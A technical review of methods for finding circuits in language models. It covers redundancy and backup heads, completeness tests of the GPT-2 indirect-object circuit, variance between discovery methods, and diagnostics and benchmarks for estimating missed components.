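Some automated methods remove connections one at a time and leave each one out if the output hardly changes. Such a method finds exactly one of the OR gate's heads. If it tests A1 first, it discards A1 because A2 still produces the output, and A2 is then essential. Testing A2 first would keep A1 instead, so two researchers could publish different circuits for the same model.

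Chen and colleagues therefore run both noising and denoising, add the two effects for each connection between components, and also compare the separate results. A connection that only noising finds belongs to an AND gate, one that only denoising finds belongs to an OR gate, and one that both find belongs to an ADDER gate. These labels make sense only if the two searches keep about the same number of connections. Otherwise, some ADDER connections appear only in the longer list and are mislabeled as AND or OR.

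They tested this in GPT-2 small on the naming task, the task about the order of years and a grammar task, with circuits of 100 to 5,000 connections. For a given size, removing the combined circuit did more damage than removing one found by noising alone, which suggests that noising had left usable alternatives in place. The improvement was largest for attribution patching. Repeated runs also gave more consistent results. But when the researchers kept only the circuit and corrupted everything else, the combined circuit generally did no better than the noising one. This makes sense, because one head of an OR gate is enough to keep the gate working.

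The recovered gates look plausible for the naming task. OR gates mostly joined heads with the same role, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head. AND gates joined heads with different roles. For example, one induction head needed input from both a duplicate-token head and a previous-token head. Chen's team also checked that removing a single OR connection has little effect, but this is weak support, because an OR connection is by definition one that had little effect when noised. Their finding that removing two AND connections did about as much damage as removing one is more convincing.

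When the circuit must be small, adding the effects from the two directions favours ADDER connections, even though noising alone already finds those. In the table, each head of the OR or AND gate gets a total of 1, while the ADDER heads get 2 and 3.

### What both directions can miss

Chen and colleagues assume for their analysis that each gate connects directly to the output. If gates feed other gates, running both directions may not be enough. Suppose the model gives the right answer when at least one of A1 and A2 works and A3 works too:

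answer = (A1 OR A2) AND A3

Suppose a behavior needs head A3 and at least one of heads A1 and A2. Corrupting A1 alone changes nothing, because A2 still works. Restoring A1 alone in a corrupted run also changes nothing, because A3 is still corrupted. The same is true of A2, so both tests miss A1 and A2. A researcher would find only A3, by corrupting it.

Noising and denoising can also both miss a backup component that is inactive until another fails. Suppose A1 supplies the answer and A2 does so only if A1 fails. Noising A1 activates A2, so the answer survives, and noising A2 changes nothing. Denoising finds A1 but not A2, because A2 is inactive in the clean run from which its activation is copied. To find A2, the researcher has to ablate A1 first and then test A2, which is how a backup head in GPT-2's naming circuit would be found. Pythia's name-movers, which seemed to help only once Xu had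 removed the S-inhibition heads, may be another example.

Mueller recommends a broader version of denoising that could help. Besides ablating a component when it's active, researchers can give it a high activation when it's inactive and see whether the behaviour appears. Forcing A2 to be active in the corrupted run would produce the answer and expose the backup. This would still fail in the case with three heads, because A3 would block the result.

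### Does overdetermination happen in language models?

Philosophers call the OR case overdetermination. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have broken it. If a cause is defined as something the effect would not have happened without, neither rock caused the bottle to break. Mueller argues that interpretability researchers adopt this definition whenever they judge a component by ablating it alone, and that they probably miss many components as a result.

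Networks have far more opportunity for redundancy than the bottle example, since thousands of neurons act in the same layer. Mueller cites evidence that developers can prune models or train smaller copies of them with little loss of performance, but says that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model as of 2024. Components with similar roles often add their effects, like the ADDER gate, and then each has a measurable effect of its own. Chen's OR connections in GPT-2 small are some evidence that simultaneous overdetermination also occurs, at least in a small model.

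Mueller suggests that redundancy may be more common for some kinds of behaviour than for others, so that study after study would miss the same kinds of component. Missing some redundant components might be acceptable if redundancy were equally common everywhere. Rushing and Nanda's observations also suggest that it isn't. Heads that copy names have backups, but previous-token and induction heads don't seem to, although Rushing and Nanda call this evidence anecdotal.

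Using more varied prompts is one easy remedy. Mueller imagines one neuron that detects geographical terms and another that detects political terms, both of which help to predict country names. On prompts that contain both kinds of term, each neuron could hide the other's effect. Prompts with only one kind would separate the two effects.

### The cost of testing sets

The general solution is to test components in combination, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. GPT-2 small has 144 heads. At ten forward passes a second, the time to ablate every possible set on one prompt would be:

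| Heads in each set | Number of sets | Time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 144 | 14 seconds |
| 2 | 10,296 | 17 minutes |
| 3 | 487,344 | 14 hours |
| 10 | about 770 trillion | 2.4 million years |

Testing all pairs of heads is therefore affordable in a small model, and it shows how the heads combine:

interaction = effect of ablating both − sum of the separate effects

With the noising effects from the gate table, the interaction is 1 for the OR gate, −1 for the AND gate and 0 for the ADDER gate. In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculated the interaction for pairs drawn from 36 heads in GPT-2 small and found values clearly different from zero. Testing pairs isn't always enough, though. If three heads can each do the same job, ablating any two of them still changes nothing.

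For larger sets, Yan's team replaces the search over combinations with gradient descent. Each component gets a mask between 0 and 1, which sets how far its activation moves towards its value on a second prompt. Training increases the joint effect on the chosen measure, while two penalties reduce the number of selected components and push each mask towards 0 or 1. All the masks start at 0.5, which helps with redundancy. When both heads of the toy OR gate are half corrupted, *x* is 1 and any further corruption lowers the output, so each head's effect becomes visible because the other is already impaired.

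The main experiments measure gender bias. One prompt begins "The technician told the customer that she", and the second prompt has "he" instead. The researchers compare the probability of a continuation that goes against the stereotype with the probability of one that fits it. The score is the factor by which the intervention multiplies this ratio, minus 1. They compared the joint search with simply taking the components that had the largest effects individually. The table shows results for heads on one set of prompts, WinoBias, and for MLP outputs on another, Professions:

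| Model and components | Share selected | Top individual scorers | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium, heads | 10% | 0.374 | 0.381 |
| GPT-2 XL, heads | 10% | 0.523 | 0.546 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, heads | 10% | 0.279 | 0.752 |
| GPT-2 small, MLP outputs | up to 5% | 84.7 | 146.4 |
| GPT-2 medium, MLP outputs | up to 5% | 103 | 68 million |

In the GPT-2 models, the heads that scored highest individually did almost as well as the joint search. In Llama, they did worse than the best of 1,000 random sets, which scored 0.322. On a third set of prompts, however, Llama's top individual scorers did better than the joint search, 0.450 to 0.366.

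The enormous scores for MLP outputs call for more caution. A ratio can grow 68-million-fold if the probability in its denominator falls almost to zero, and a set of components that causes such a fall may be disrupting the model instead of carrying its information about gender. The paper reports similar gains on factual prompts, with scores of up to about 21,000. But it defines the measure for those prompts as a difference between two probabilities, which can't exceed 1, so the scores must come from a different formula. The scores also appear to have been computed on the same prompts that guided the search, which would favour the more flexible method.

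Methods with similar scores can also select very different heads. With 20 per cent of GPT-2 small's heads, the two methods scored 0.111 and 0.115 on WinoBias, but by the overlap that Yan and colleagues report, only about 17 of the 28 heads were the same. A researcher could use either set to change the model's behaviour, but an explanation of that behaviour would describe a different mechanism depending on the set chosen.

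Saving compute is no longer a strong reason to test heads one at a time. In GPT-2 medium, the joint search on WinoBias took about 5 minutes, while ablating each head separately took 8. A greedy search, which at each step adds the head that most increases the joint effect, found slightly better sets than either method but took almost 17 hours.

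## How complete are published circuits?

The best-known circuit in a language model is the one GPT-2 small uses to complete sentences such as "When Anna and Mark went to the park, Mark gave a book to". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, described it as 26 attention heads in seven groups. They chose the heads by intervening on the model instead of using a quick score, looked for backup heads, and measured how much the circuit left out. If even this circuit has large gaps, circuits that researchers have checked less carefully probably have them too.

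### Working back from the output

Across 100,000 such sentences, GPT-2 small favors the right name ("Anna") over the wrong one ("Mark") by an average of 3.56 logits. To find the heads responsible, Wang and colleagues developed path patching, which tests one route at a time. They replace a head's output with its value from a sentence with three unrelated names, but pass the change only to a chosen receiver and keep all the other heads on the way at their original values. The route matters if this change reduces the model's preference for the right name.

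They started with the output as the receiver and then worked backwards:

| Receiver | Heads found | What the heads do |
|---|---|---|
| The output | 3 name-movers | Attend to "Anna" and copy it |
| The output | 2 negative name-movers | Attend to names and lower their scores |
| Queries of the name-movers | 4 S-inhibition heads | Steer the name-movers away from "Mark" |
| Values and keys of the S-inhibition heads | 3 duplicate-token heads and 4 induction heads | Signal that "Mark" has appeared before, and where |
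| Keys of the induction heads | 2 previous-token heads | Label the token after the first "Mark" |

The name-movers gave "Anna" 59 per cent of their attention on average. Attention was not a criterion for choosing them, so this shared pattern is independent evidence of how they work. The negative name-movers have the same pattern but lower the score of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues speculate that this keeps the model from being too confident when it is wrong.

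Working backwards finds heads that direct logit attribution would miss, such as the duplicate-token heads, which act at the second "Mark" and have no direct effect on the prediction. But each step depends on the one before, and the researchers followed only some of the possible routes. They traced the name-movers' queries but not their keys or values, which they expected to contain little beyond the names themselves. The published circuit could therefore be missing a head that influences the answer through the name-movers' keys.

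The circuit also has no MLPs. The model could still do the task when any single MLP after the first layer was removed, but not when all of them were removed together. Some of that failure may come from general damage, since this removes 11 of the model's 12 MLPs. Wang and colleagues left the question to future work.

### Backup heads and a simpler circuit

When the researchers removed all three name-movers at once, the lead fell by only 5 per cent. They repeated path patching in the damaged model and found other heads that now wrote the right name. Eight of these had effects above 2 per cent and belonged to no other group, so they added them to the circuit as backup name-movers, a choice they describe as arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like ordinary name-movers, two copy both names about equally, and two attend mainly to "Mark". The negative heads pushed the right name down less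 than before, and one began to raise it, so the backups produced only part of the recovery.

Wang and colleagues also built a simpler circuit for comparison, with 13 heads instead of 26. It has no backup or negative heads and fewer induction and duplicate-token heads. They ran each circuit with all heads outside it fixed at an average value. The simpler circuit's lead was within 0.1 logits of the intact model's, while the full circuit's lead was 0.46 logits lower than the model's.

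By this measure, the circuit that leaves out half the heads is better. This is probably because some of the omitted heads raise the right name's score and others lower it, so the effects of omitting them roughly cancel. A circuit can therefore match the model's ordinary performance even when it is far from complete.

### The completeness criterion

Wang and colleagues therefore added a stricter requirement. If a circuit contains everything the model uses, then removing the same heads from both should affect them equally:

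incompleteness(*K*) = |*F*(*C* without *K*) − *F*(*M* without *K*)|

*M* is the model, *C* is the circuit, *K* is any set of heads in the circuit, and *F* is the right name's average lead over the wrong one. The circuit is complete if this score is small for every *K*.

Suppose a model has two identical chains of heads, either of which can produce the answer, and a researcher's circuit includes only the first. With nothing removed, the circuit and the model both work, so the score is zero. If *K* is the whole first chain, removing it leaves nothing in the circuit, but the model still answers through the second chain, so the score is large.

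A gap between the circuit and the model may appear only for certain choices of *K*. If a researcher removes one name-mover from both the 13-head circuit and the model, two remain in each, and the backups missing from the circuit may make little difference, but they matter once all three name-movers are gone. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and testing all of them in both the circuit and the model would take about five months for a single prompt at ten forward passes a second.

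The researchers instead chose subsets in three ways:

| Choice of *K* | Gaps in the 26-head circuit | Gaps in the 13-head circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Ten random sets | Small | Large |
| A whole group, such as all the name-movers | Small | Large |
| Ten sets from a greedy search | Up to 3.09 logits | Similarly large |

The greedy search built each set one head at a time to make the score as large as possible. The largest score it found, 3.09 logits, is 87 per cent of the intact model's lead. That gap is far too large to ignore, but it doesn't mean that 87 per cent of the mechanism is missing, because the score doesn't identify the missing heads or measure what they do in the undamaged model. More natural tests had suggested that the circuit was complete. The sets that revealed the gap mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation, so a researcher would be unlikely to think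 of testing them.

Wang and colleagues also checked whether the circuit included heads that do nothing. For each of its 26 heads, they found a set of other heads whose removal made that head account for at least 1 per cent of the lead. The circuit therefore has good precision, meaning that the heads it includes matter, but its recall is in doubt because it may leave out others that matter too.

### Strict tests of six circuits

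Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned similar requirements into statistical tests:

- Equivalence: on a random prompt, the circuit and the model are equally likely to do better.
- Independence: after the circuit's removal, how well the rest of the model does on a prompt is unrelated to how well the intact model does.
- Minimality: no connection in the circuit matters as little as the connections on a random path added to it.

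They applied the tests to two circuits that had been built into models by hand and four that researchers had discovered in trained models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both hand-built circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Naming task | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Order of years | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Completing code documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |

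Independence is the most relevant test for completeness. The naming circuit fails it, which means that the rest of GPT-2 small still contains information relevant to the task. The circuit also fails minimality, so it has unnecessary connections as well as gaps. This second failure is compatible with the 1 per cent result, because that result concerned whole heads and the researchers could remove other heads first.

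A good circuit can fail these tests. One that scored 1 per cent below the model on every prompt would fail the equivalence test because it would never do better than the model. With enough prompts, a very weak relationship can be enough to fail the independence test. Shi and colleagues stress that the discovered circuits are far from random subnetworks, and they could remove 20 per cent of the connections from two of the circuits with little effect.

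### Would another method find the same circuit?

Tracing routes by hand takes a lot of work, so many later studies use gradients to score every connection and keep those with the highest scores. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the prompts and settings. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index:

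overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

Researchers drew 100 random samples, with replacement, from the same set of prompts and ran the circuit search on each sample. Across three models and three tasks, the average overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.561, where overlap is the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. If two circuits of equal size have this overlap, about 72 per cent of the connections in each also appear in the other.

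Some of this variation is in the effects themselves. When Méloux and colleagues patched every connection in GPT-2 small exactly, the standard deviation of a connection's effect across prompts was often about half its mean. For gradient estimates of these effects, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean. Whether a connection near the cut-off is included in the circuit can therefore depend on the sample of prompts.

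The settings can matter even more. On the task about the order of years, the researchers tried seven versions of the gradient method in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The most typical result was a circuit of 28 connections. Another version produced a circuit of 10, only three of which were among the 28. Each circuit's output differed from the full model's on about a fifth of prompts, so accuracy gives little reason to prefer either.

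The low overlaps on the naming task are weaker evidence, because none of the circuits compared reproduced the behaviour. They had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the model on at least 69 per cent of prompts, so their differences are little guide to whether good circuits would agree.

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, investigated where the variation comes from. One source is the score. The standard method is a form of integrated gradients that follows a series of inputs between the two prompts. It gives the gradient at every step equal weight, even if the activation hardly changes during some of them. Their alternative, CEAP, weights each gradient by the change that goes with it:

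CEAP score = sum over steps of (gradient × change in activation during that step)

Suppose an activation rises by 0.9 in the first step, where the gradient is a constant 2, and by 0.1 in the second, where the gradient is a constant 0. The output rises by 1.8, which is the score CEAP gives. The standard method multiplies the total change by the average gradient and gives 1. In experiments with four samples of 1,000 prompts, CEAP's circuits overlapped with one another across samples at least as much as the standard method's did. Better estimates can therefore remove some of the instability.

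The second source is the wording of the prompts, which better estimates can't remove. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts on subject-verb agreement, where GPT-2 small has to continue a phrase like "The book on the table" with a singular verb. The sentence templates fell into two groups, with substantial overlap between circuits in the same group and almost none across groups. The naming task also showed differences between templates. Wang and colleagues averaged their results over 15 templates, so their 26-head circuit may combine several circuits and leave out heads that matter for only a few templates.

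Wu and colleagues argue that a task can appear in countless templates, so it may be infeasible to find a circuit that covers them all. The conference abstract of *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* calls it impossible, which the evidence doesn't support. The agreement templates formed only two groups, so a new template might well use a circuit that researchers have already found. Méloux and colleagues also found an average overlap of 0.80 between circuits after paraphrasing prompts, although they compared circuits for whole datasets, which could hide differences between individual templates.

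### An overlap that depended on tie-breaking

Even when the circuits are fixed, a small choice in how to compare them can change the conclusion. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, Sheng and Fu (2026) trained transformers with 1,024 heads to predict the next step in short logical proofs. They tested whether an ordinary model and one with 75 per cent of its weights held at zero used the same heads. For each task, they extracted circuits from both models, counted the connections in each circuit that passed through each head, and kept the ten heads with the most.

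The average overlap of 0.666 between the two lists is weak evidence that the models share many of their important heads, because it depended on how the software broke ties. Many heads had the same count, and the software chose among them in numerical order. When Sheng and Fu broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

They also compared the original selections with a causal test of every head. Nine tasks with ten heads each gave 90 selections per model. The table shows how many were among the 100 heads with the largest measured effects on that task:

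| Causal test | Ordinary model | Sparse model | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | 31 of 90 | 46 of 90 | 8.79 |
| Activation patching | 32 of 90 | 39 of 90 | 8.79 |

The connection count is clearly informative, since selecting heads this way found 3.5 to 5.2 times as many in the top tenth as chance would. Still, 44 to 59 of the 90 selections fell outside the top tenth. Some of those may matter only in combination with others, which a test of single heads would miss. The selected heads were also concentrated in particular layers, so random heads from the same layers would be a fairer comparison, and more than 8.79 of them might fall in the top tenth.

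The comparison is a weak measure of recall, because a list of ten can include at most ten of the top 100 heads. Counting how many of the ten strongest heads were on each list would be more useful.

Overlap figures also need a baseline. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable. In the sparse model, repeated extractions gave an overlap of about 0.8 between groups of connections, but random selection from the same candidates gave 0.75 to 0.77.

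### Several circuits can fit the same behaviour

Two studies can find different circuits for the same behaviour without either being wrong. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied a network small enough that they could test every possible circuit. It had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They ran each subnetwork on its own, and 85 gave the right answer every time. For each of these circuits, they found an average of 535.8 consistent ways to label the neurons as logic gates.

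Statisticians call a quantity non-identifiable if even unlimited data could not determine it. This is different from a filter wrongly rejecting an important head, which a researcher can correct by testing that head. In the XOR network, the researchers tested every circuit without a filter, and the criterion still did not single one out. Similarly, if two heads act as an OR gate, a circuit with either head reproduces the behaviour, and no number of extra prompts will show which is "the" circuit.

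Researchers can define recall for components whose individual effects exceed a threshold, provided they specify the causal test. But when several circuits would each be enough to produce the behavior, there is no single list to measure recall against unless researchers decide to count the parts of all of them.

A stricter criterion would probably reduce the number of circuits. The 85 circuits only had to give the right answers in isolation, and two circuits count as different even if only one connection separates them. The completeness criterion would rule out a circuit that omits a working alternative. Méloux and colleagues also point out that uniqueness may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control the network.

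It is unclear how far the result applies to language models. In the small networks, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, but it fell when a network had to learn several tasks. Language models are far larger but learn far more tasks. Sheng and Fu cite a 2026 study in which Xi Chen and colleagues searched language models for faithful circuits with little overlap and found several for the same task. Noisy estimates would also cause the variation between samples of prompts, so it doesn't prove non-identifiability, as Méloux and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper.

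### Does a head do what the circuit says it does?

A published circuit usually assigns each head a role, and that role can be wrong even if the head belongs in the circuit. *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) tested such claims in three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B had to add or subtract clock times. Ablating five selected heads lowered the log probability of the right answer by 1.875 on these problems, compared with at most 0.486 on other kinds. Probes could read information about the task from these heads. Restoring the normal activation of the leading head, L0H0, in the prompt repaired 82 per cent of the damage from ablating that head.

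A control experiment undermines the evidence that L0H0 signals to later layers whether to add or subtract. Moving the head's activation from an addition prompt to a subtraction prompt raised the log probability of the sum by 1.209, as expected if the head had this role. But moving the activation from another subtraction prompt raised it by 1.338, so the head was carrying something general about the prompt.

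None of the heads that Quirke tested transferred an operation cleanly, though the full test covered only about 8 of the 15 combinations of model and problem type. Quirke leaves open the possibility that some component can. In Qwen, the same kind of intervention could supply a task when the prompt did not specify one but could not override an explicit instruction, so the method may be too weak for the harder case. The study also selected its heads by ablation, which can miss components with backups, and did not test whether MLPs carry the operation.

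The naming circuit does better on this kind of test. Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs on the original sentences with those from sentences where the two names had swapped places. The right name's average lead fell from 3.55 logits to −0.99, so the model now tended to prefer "Mark". This is strong evidence that these heads carry information about where the repeated name first appeared.

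### What attribution graphs leave out

Attribution graphs, which Emmanuel Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced in 2025, trace a model's answer to a single prompt back through learned features. The method replaces the model's MLPs with an approximation made of more interpretable features and calculates how much each active feature contributes to later ones. The full graph is too large to read, so the researchers prune the features and connections that have little influence on the answer. Pruning can remove many small contributions even if they add up to a large one.

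The method also holds the attention patterns fixed at their values on the original prompt. In the naming task, the S-inhibition heads work by changing where the name-movers attend. With the patterns fixed, a graph could show information about "Anna" reaching the output, but not why the name-movers read from "Anna" instead of "Mark". Ameisen and colleagues list this as a limitation and acknowledge that a graph can miss the most interesting part of a computation. Pruning less wouldn't recover these effects on attention, because the method never calculates them.

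### Cherry-picking and the case for partial circuits

Critics also accuse circuit researchers of cherry-picking. A network contains so many subnetworks that anyone who examines enough of them will find some with a neat explanation, and researchers rarely correct for how many they examined or explain why they chose their task. Vivek Ramanujan and colleagues showed in 2020 that even networks with random, untrained weights contain subnetworks that classify images well, so finding a subnetwork that performs a task isn't remarkable in itself.

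Wang and colleagues say they chose the naming task partly because a simple algorithm can solve it. Choosing tasks this way probably favours behaviours whose circuits are easier to find. If so, the naming circuit is likely to have smaller gaps than a circuit for a more complex behaviour. The criticism applies less to the individual heads, because the researchers tested them by intervention and Xu later found heads with similar roles in larger models, although their importance varied.

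The main defence of partial circuits is that they can still be useful. Wang and colleagues used theirs to predict a weakness in GPT-2 small. In their circuit, the model finds the right name by detecting which name has appeared twice, so repeating the right name too should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Anna had a good day" before the final one, the model ranked the wrong name higher on 23.4 per cent of prompts, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence repeated "Mark" instead, the rate was 0.4 per cent. The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these prompts without knowing the circuit.

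Sheng and Fu cite a broader version of this reply from Neel Nanda and colleagues, who argued in 2025 that fully reverse-engineering large models may be unrealistic, and that researchers should aim for partial understanding and check it on practical tasks. The results from Shi and colleagues are consistent with both sides, since the naming circuit is much better than a random subnetwork but fails every strict test. The circuit was good enough to predict which sentences would confuse the model, but it would be a poor guide to disabling the behaviour, because removing only the three heads that normally copy the name would lower the right answer's lead by just 5 per cent.

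## How can missed components be found and counted?

No single check finds every missed component. Some checks estimate how many were missed, some put an upper bound on the size of the largest one, and others show only that the shortlist is better than a random choice.

| Check | What it can establish | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every component | The effect of each component on its own | At least one run of the model per component |
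| Testing a random sample of rejects | A rough count of the misses | One run per sampled component |
| Patching random subsets of rejects | An upper limit on the largest single miss | Often thousands of runs, but far fewer than testing everything in a large model |
| Matched-random controls | That the shortlist beats chance | One run per random set |
| A second, different filter | More candidates, and a rough count of what both filters missed | One more score per component, plus tests of the new candidates |
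| Formal verification | A limit on the joint effect of all the rejects, for inputs close to given examples | Minutes to hours per circuit, even in tiny networks |

### Testing everything

In a small model, the simplest solution is to drop the filter, as Huang did for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small.

But the result depends on ablating each head correctly. A GPT-2 attention module joins the outputs of its heads into one long vector, then multiplies this vector by a matrix that mixes them. To remove one head, the code must zero that head's part of the vector before the mixing. Huang found existing code that zeroed the same positions after the mixing, which removes a blend of all the heads. Across the 144 heads, the effects measured with the faulty code correlated at only 0.057 with the correct ones. The two top-five lists had no heads in common, so a researcher using the faulty code would have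 tested every head and still missed all of the correct top five.

Averaging over prompts can also hide a component. Kramár and colleagues noticed a few components that had a real effect only when the prompt contained one particular name.

Researchers can test thousands of components exhaustively if they accept rougher measurements. Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, studied Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in single cells. In earlier work, Kendiukhov had ablated 30 SAE features in one layer, chosen for their clear biological labels, and measured the effects on features in later layers, which took 7.5 hours. The new study ablated 4,065 features in 17.7 hours by using 20 cells per feature instead of 200 and measuring effects in 3 later layers instead of 12.

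Of the 20 features with the most links to later features, 8 had no biological label, so the earlier filter could not have selected them. Kendiukhov calls this a systematic bias, but about 46 per cent of all the features had no label, so a random sample of 20 would contain about nine unlabelled features. A simpler interpretation is that whether a feature has a label is almost unrelated to how many links it has, which is enough reason not to filter by label.

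Some of the links are probably noise, because the study used only 20 cells per feature. The links also measure effects on other features, not on the model's output. The study skipped features that were active less than 0.1 per cent of the time, about 500 of the roughly 4,600 in the dictionary.

### An upper limit on the largest miss

For models with millions of components, Kramár and colleagues offer a diagnostic that tests many rejects at once:

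1. Rank the components by gradient score and set aside the top *K*.
2. Form a random subset of the rest by including each component with probability *p*.
3. Patch the whole subset in one run and record the effect. Repeat this with many subsets.
4. For each component, compare the subsets that include it with those that don't:

estimated effect = average effect of subsets with it − average effect of subsets without it

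5. Turn each estimate into an upper limit, and take the largest limit.

Suppose the subsets that include a rejected neuron change the answer by 0.62 logits on average, and the others change it by 0.20. The neuron's estimated effect is 0.42. If the standard error is 0.10, the 95 per cent upper limit is about 0.42 + 1.64 × 0.10 = 0.58. If no other rejected component has a higher limit, the researcher can conclude that the filter missed no single effect above 0.58. Kramár and colleagues make this comparison with Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming they are equally noisy. They look for the lowest threshold at which the test rules out a larger effect for every rejected component.

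The method saves work because each run gives information about every component. If effects simply add up and all the runs use the same pair of prompts, then

standard error ≈ √(sum of the other rejects' squared effects / number of runs)

If a million rejected neurons each have an effect of 0.001, then 10,000 runs give a standard error of 0.01. The worst of the million estimates will be off by about five standard errors, so the final limit is about 0.07. Testing every neuron would take 100 times as many runs. By the same formula, large effects would add most of the noise, so it helps to set aside the top scorers first.

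Kramár's team tried this diagnostic with a shortlist of 1,024. On a single pair of prompts, it detected the largest real miss fairly early. On a set of prompts where the filter had made no large miss, the limit kept falling as they added runs. The diagnostic takes relatively little compute for large sets of prompts, because each random subset can use a different pair.

### When redundancy defeats the diagnostic

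The limit is reliable only if the effect of a subset is roughly the sum of its members' effects. If pairs of components interact, Kramár and colleagues show that the average estimate becomes

true effect + *p* × (sum of the component's interactions with the other rejects)

Negative interactions, in which two components' effects overlap, can make the limit too low. Suppose the filter rejected eleven heads that work in sequence, so patching any one of them destroys the behaviour and has an effect of 1. If *p* is 0.1, a subset that contains one of these heads also contains another about 65 per cent of the time. Patching the first head then changes nothing, so its estimated effect is 0.35 instead of 1. Lowering *p* to 0.01 raises the estimate to 0.90, but each head then appears in few subsets, so a study with varied prompts needs many more runs.

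Kendiukhov's results suggest that such overlap is common in Geneformer. Ablating two related features together produced 74 per cent of the sum of their separate effects, and ablating three produced 59 per cent. In most of these groups, the features all came from the same biological pathway, where overlap is most likely, but the one group of three that mixed pathways produced 56 per cent.

The limit on single effects can be correct even when two heads back each other up and ablating both has an effect of 1. If both heads were rejected, some subsets will contain both, and the heads' estimated effects will rise a little. But if one head is on the shortlist, it stays intact in every run, so its rejected backup never shows any effect. To find such backups, a researcher could ablate the shortlist and repeat the diagnostic on the remaining components.

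### What random controls can and can't detect

Many studies compare their shortlist with random components instead. Huang's five copying heads had an average effect of 0.412 nats (units of natural-log probability), compared with 0.029 for heads drawn at random from the whole model. None of 1,000 random draws from the whole model matched the effect of the selected five, nor did any of 1,000 draws from the same layers.

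Three of the selected heads are in the first layer, so each matched control draw took three different heads from that layer, excluding the selected ones. This prevented one strong head from being counted more than once and kept the selected heads out of their own control group. Huang had already measured every head, so the 1,000 draws needed no further runs.

This is strong evidence that the five heads matter for copying. The comparison with arithmetic was inconclusive in GPT-2 but showed a clear difference in the smaller DistilGPT2.

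Random controls are much less useful for finding what a filter missed. Suppose it rejected 30 heads, and one of them has an effect of 0.6. A random draw of five includes that head one time in six. Compare this with 30 rejects that each have a tiny effect:

| | One head with 0.6, the rest with 0 | Thirty heads with 0.02 each |
|---|---|---|
| Average total effect of five random heads | 0.10 | 0.10 |
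| Total effect in a single draw | 0.6 one time in six, otherwise 0 | Always 0.10 |

The averages are identical, so the important head can't be detected from the average alone. The spread between draws reveals it if there are enough draws. With ten draws, there is a 16 per cent chance that all of them miss the head. In Xu's naming experiment, the random sets for OLMoE's S-inhibition heads had a standard deviation of 13.5 points, which was larger than their average effect. That spread suggests that a few unselected heads in those layers matter a lot, unless some of the random sets included selected heads.

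Dividing the 30 rejects into six groups of five and ablating each group once would take no more effort. One group contains the important head, and ablating that group's heads one at a time identifies it in five more runs. The search can fail if two heads in a group have effects that cancel, or if a backup component compensates for the ablation.

### Models with known circuits

The checks so far apply to a single study. To learn how often a filter fails in general, researchers can test it on a model whose circuit they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns a human-readable program, such as one that sorts a list, into the weights of a transformer. The program determines what each component does, so researchers can calculate a filter's recall exactly. *TracrBench* (Thurnherr and Scheurer, 2024) provides 121 such programs with their compiled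 models.

Compiled weights look very different from trained ones, so *InterpBench* (2024), by Gupta and colleagues, contains 86 small transformers trained to follow a chosen algorithm. The training rewards a model when swapping a component's activation between two inputs has the same effect as swapping the matching variable in the algorithm. It penalises the model when components outside the circuit affect the output. This training makes the correct answer clear, but it removes the backups that cause many misses in ordinary models.

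Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their models are very small and perform only one task each. They argue that a method that fails on them won't be reliable on a large language model. Results from the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) cast some doubt on this. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, trained a model with a known circuit for the naming task and compared it with ordinary models such as GPT-2 small. For the known circuit, they report the chance that a random connection from the circuit ranks above a random one from outside it. For GPT-2, which has no known answer, they report how far the circuit's behaviour is from the model's:

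| How the method scores connections | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Patching each connection exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, with averages as replacements | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Gradient, with replacements from another prompt | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients along the activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

Exact patching was the best method on GPT-2 but worse than chance on the known circuit. Mueller's team suggests it might have done badly in some tests because they ran it on fewer examples. But too few examples should push a score towards 0.5, not below it, so something about the model or the ranking probably contributed too. The two columns also use different measures, and the GPT-2 measure favours methods that, like the evaluation, take replacements from another prompt. On this evidence, success on a known circuit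 is a poor guide to which method will work best on a naturally trained model.

### What MIB measures, and which methods lead

For ordinary models, MIB patches everything outside a circuit and calculates

faithfulness = (*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing kept)) / (*m*(whole model) − *m*(nothing kept))

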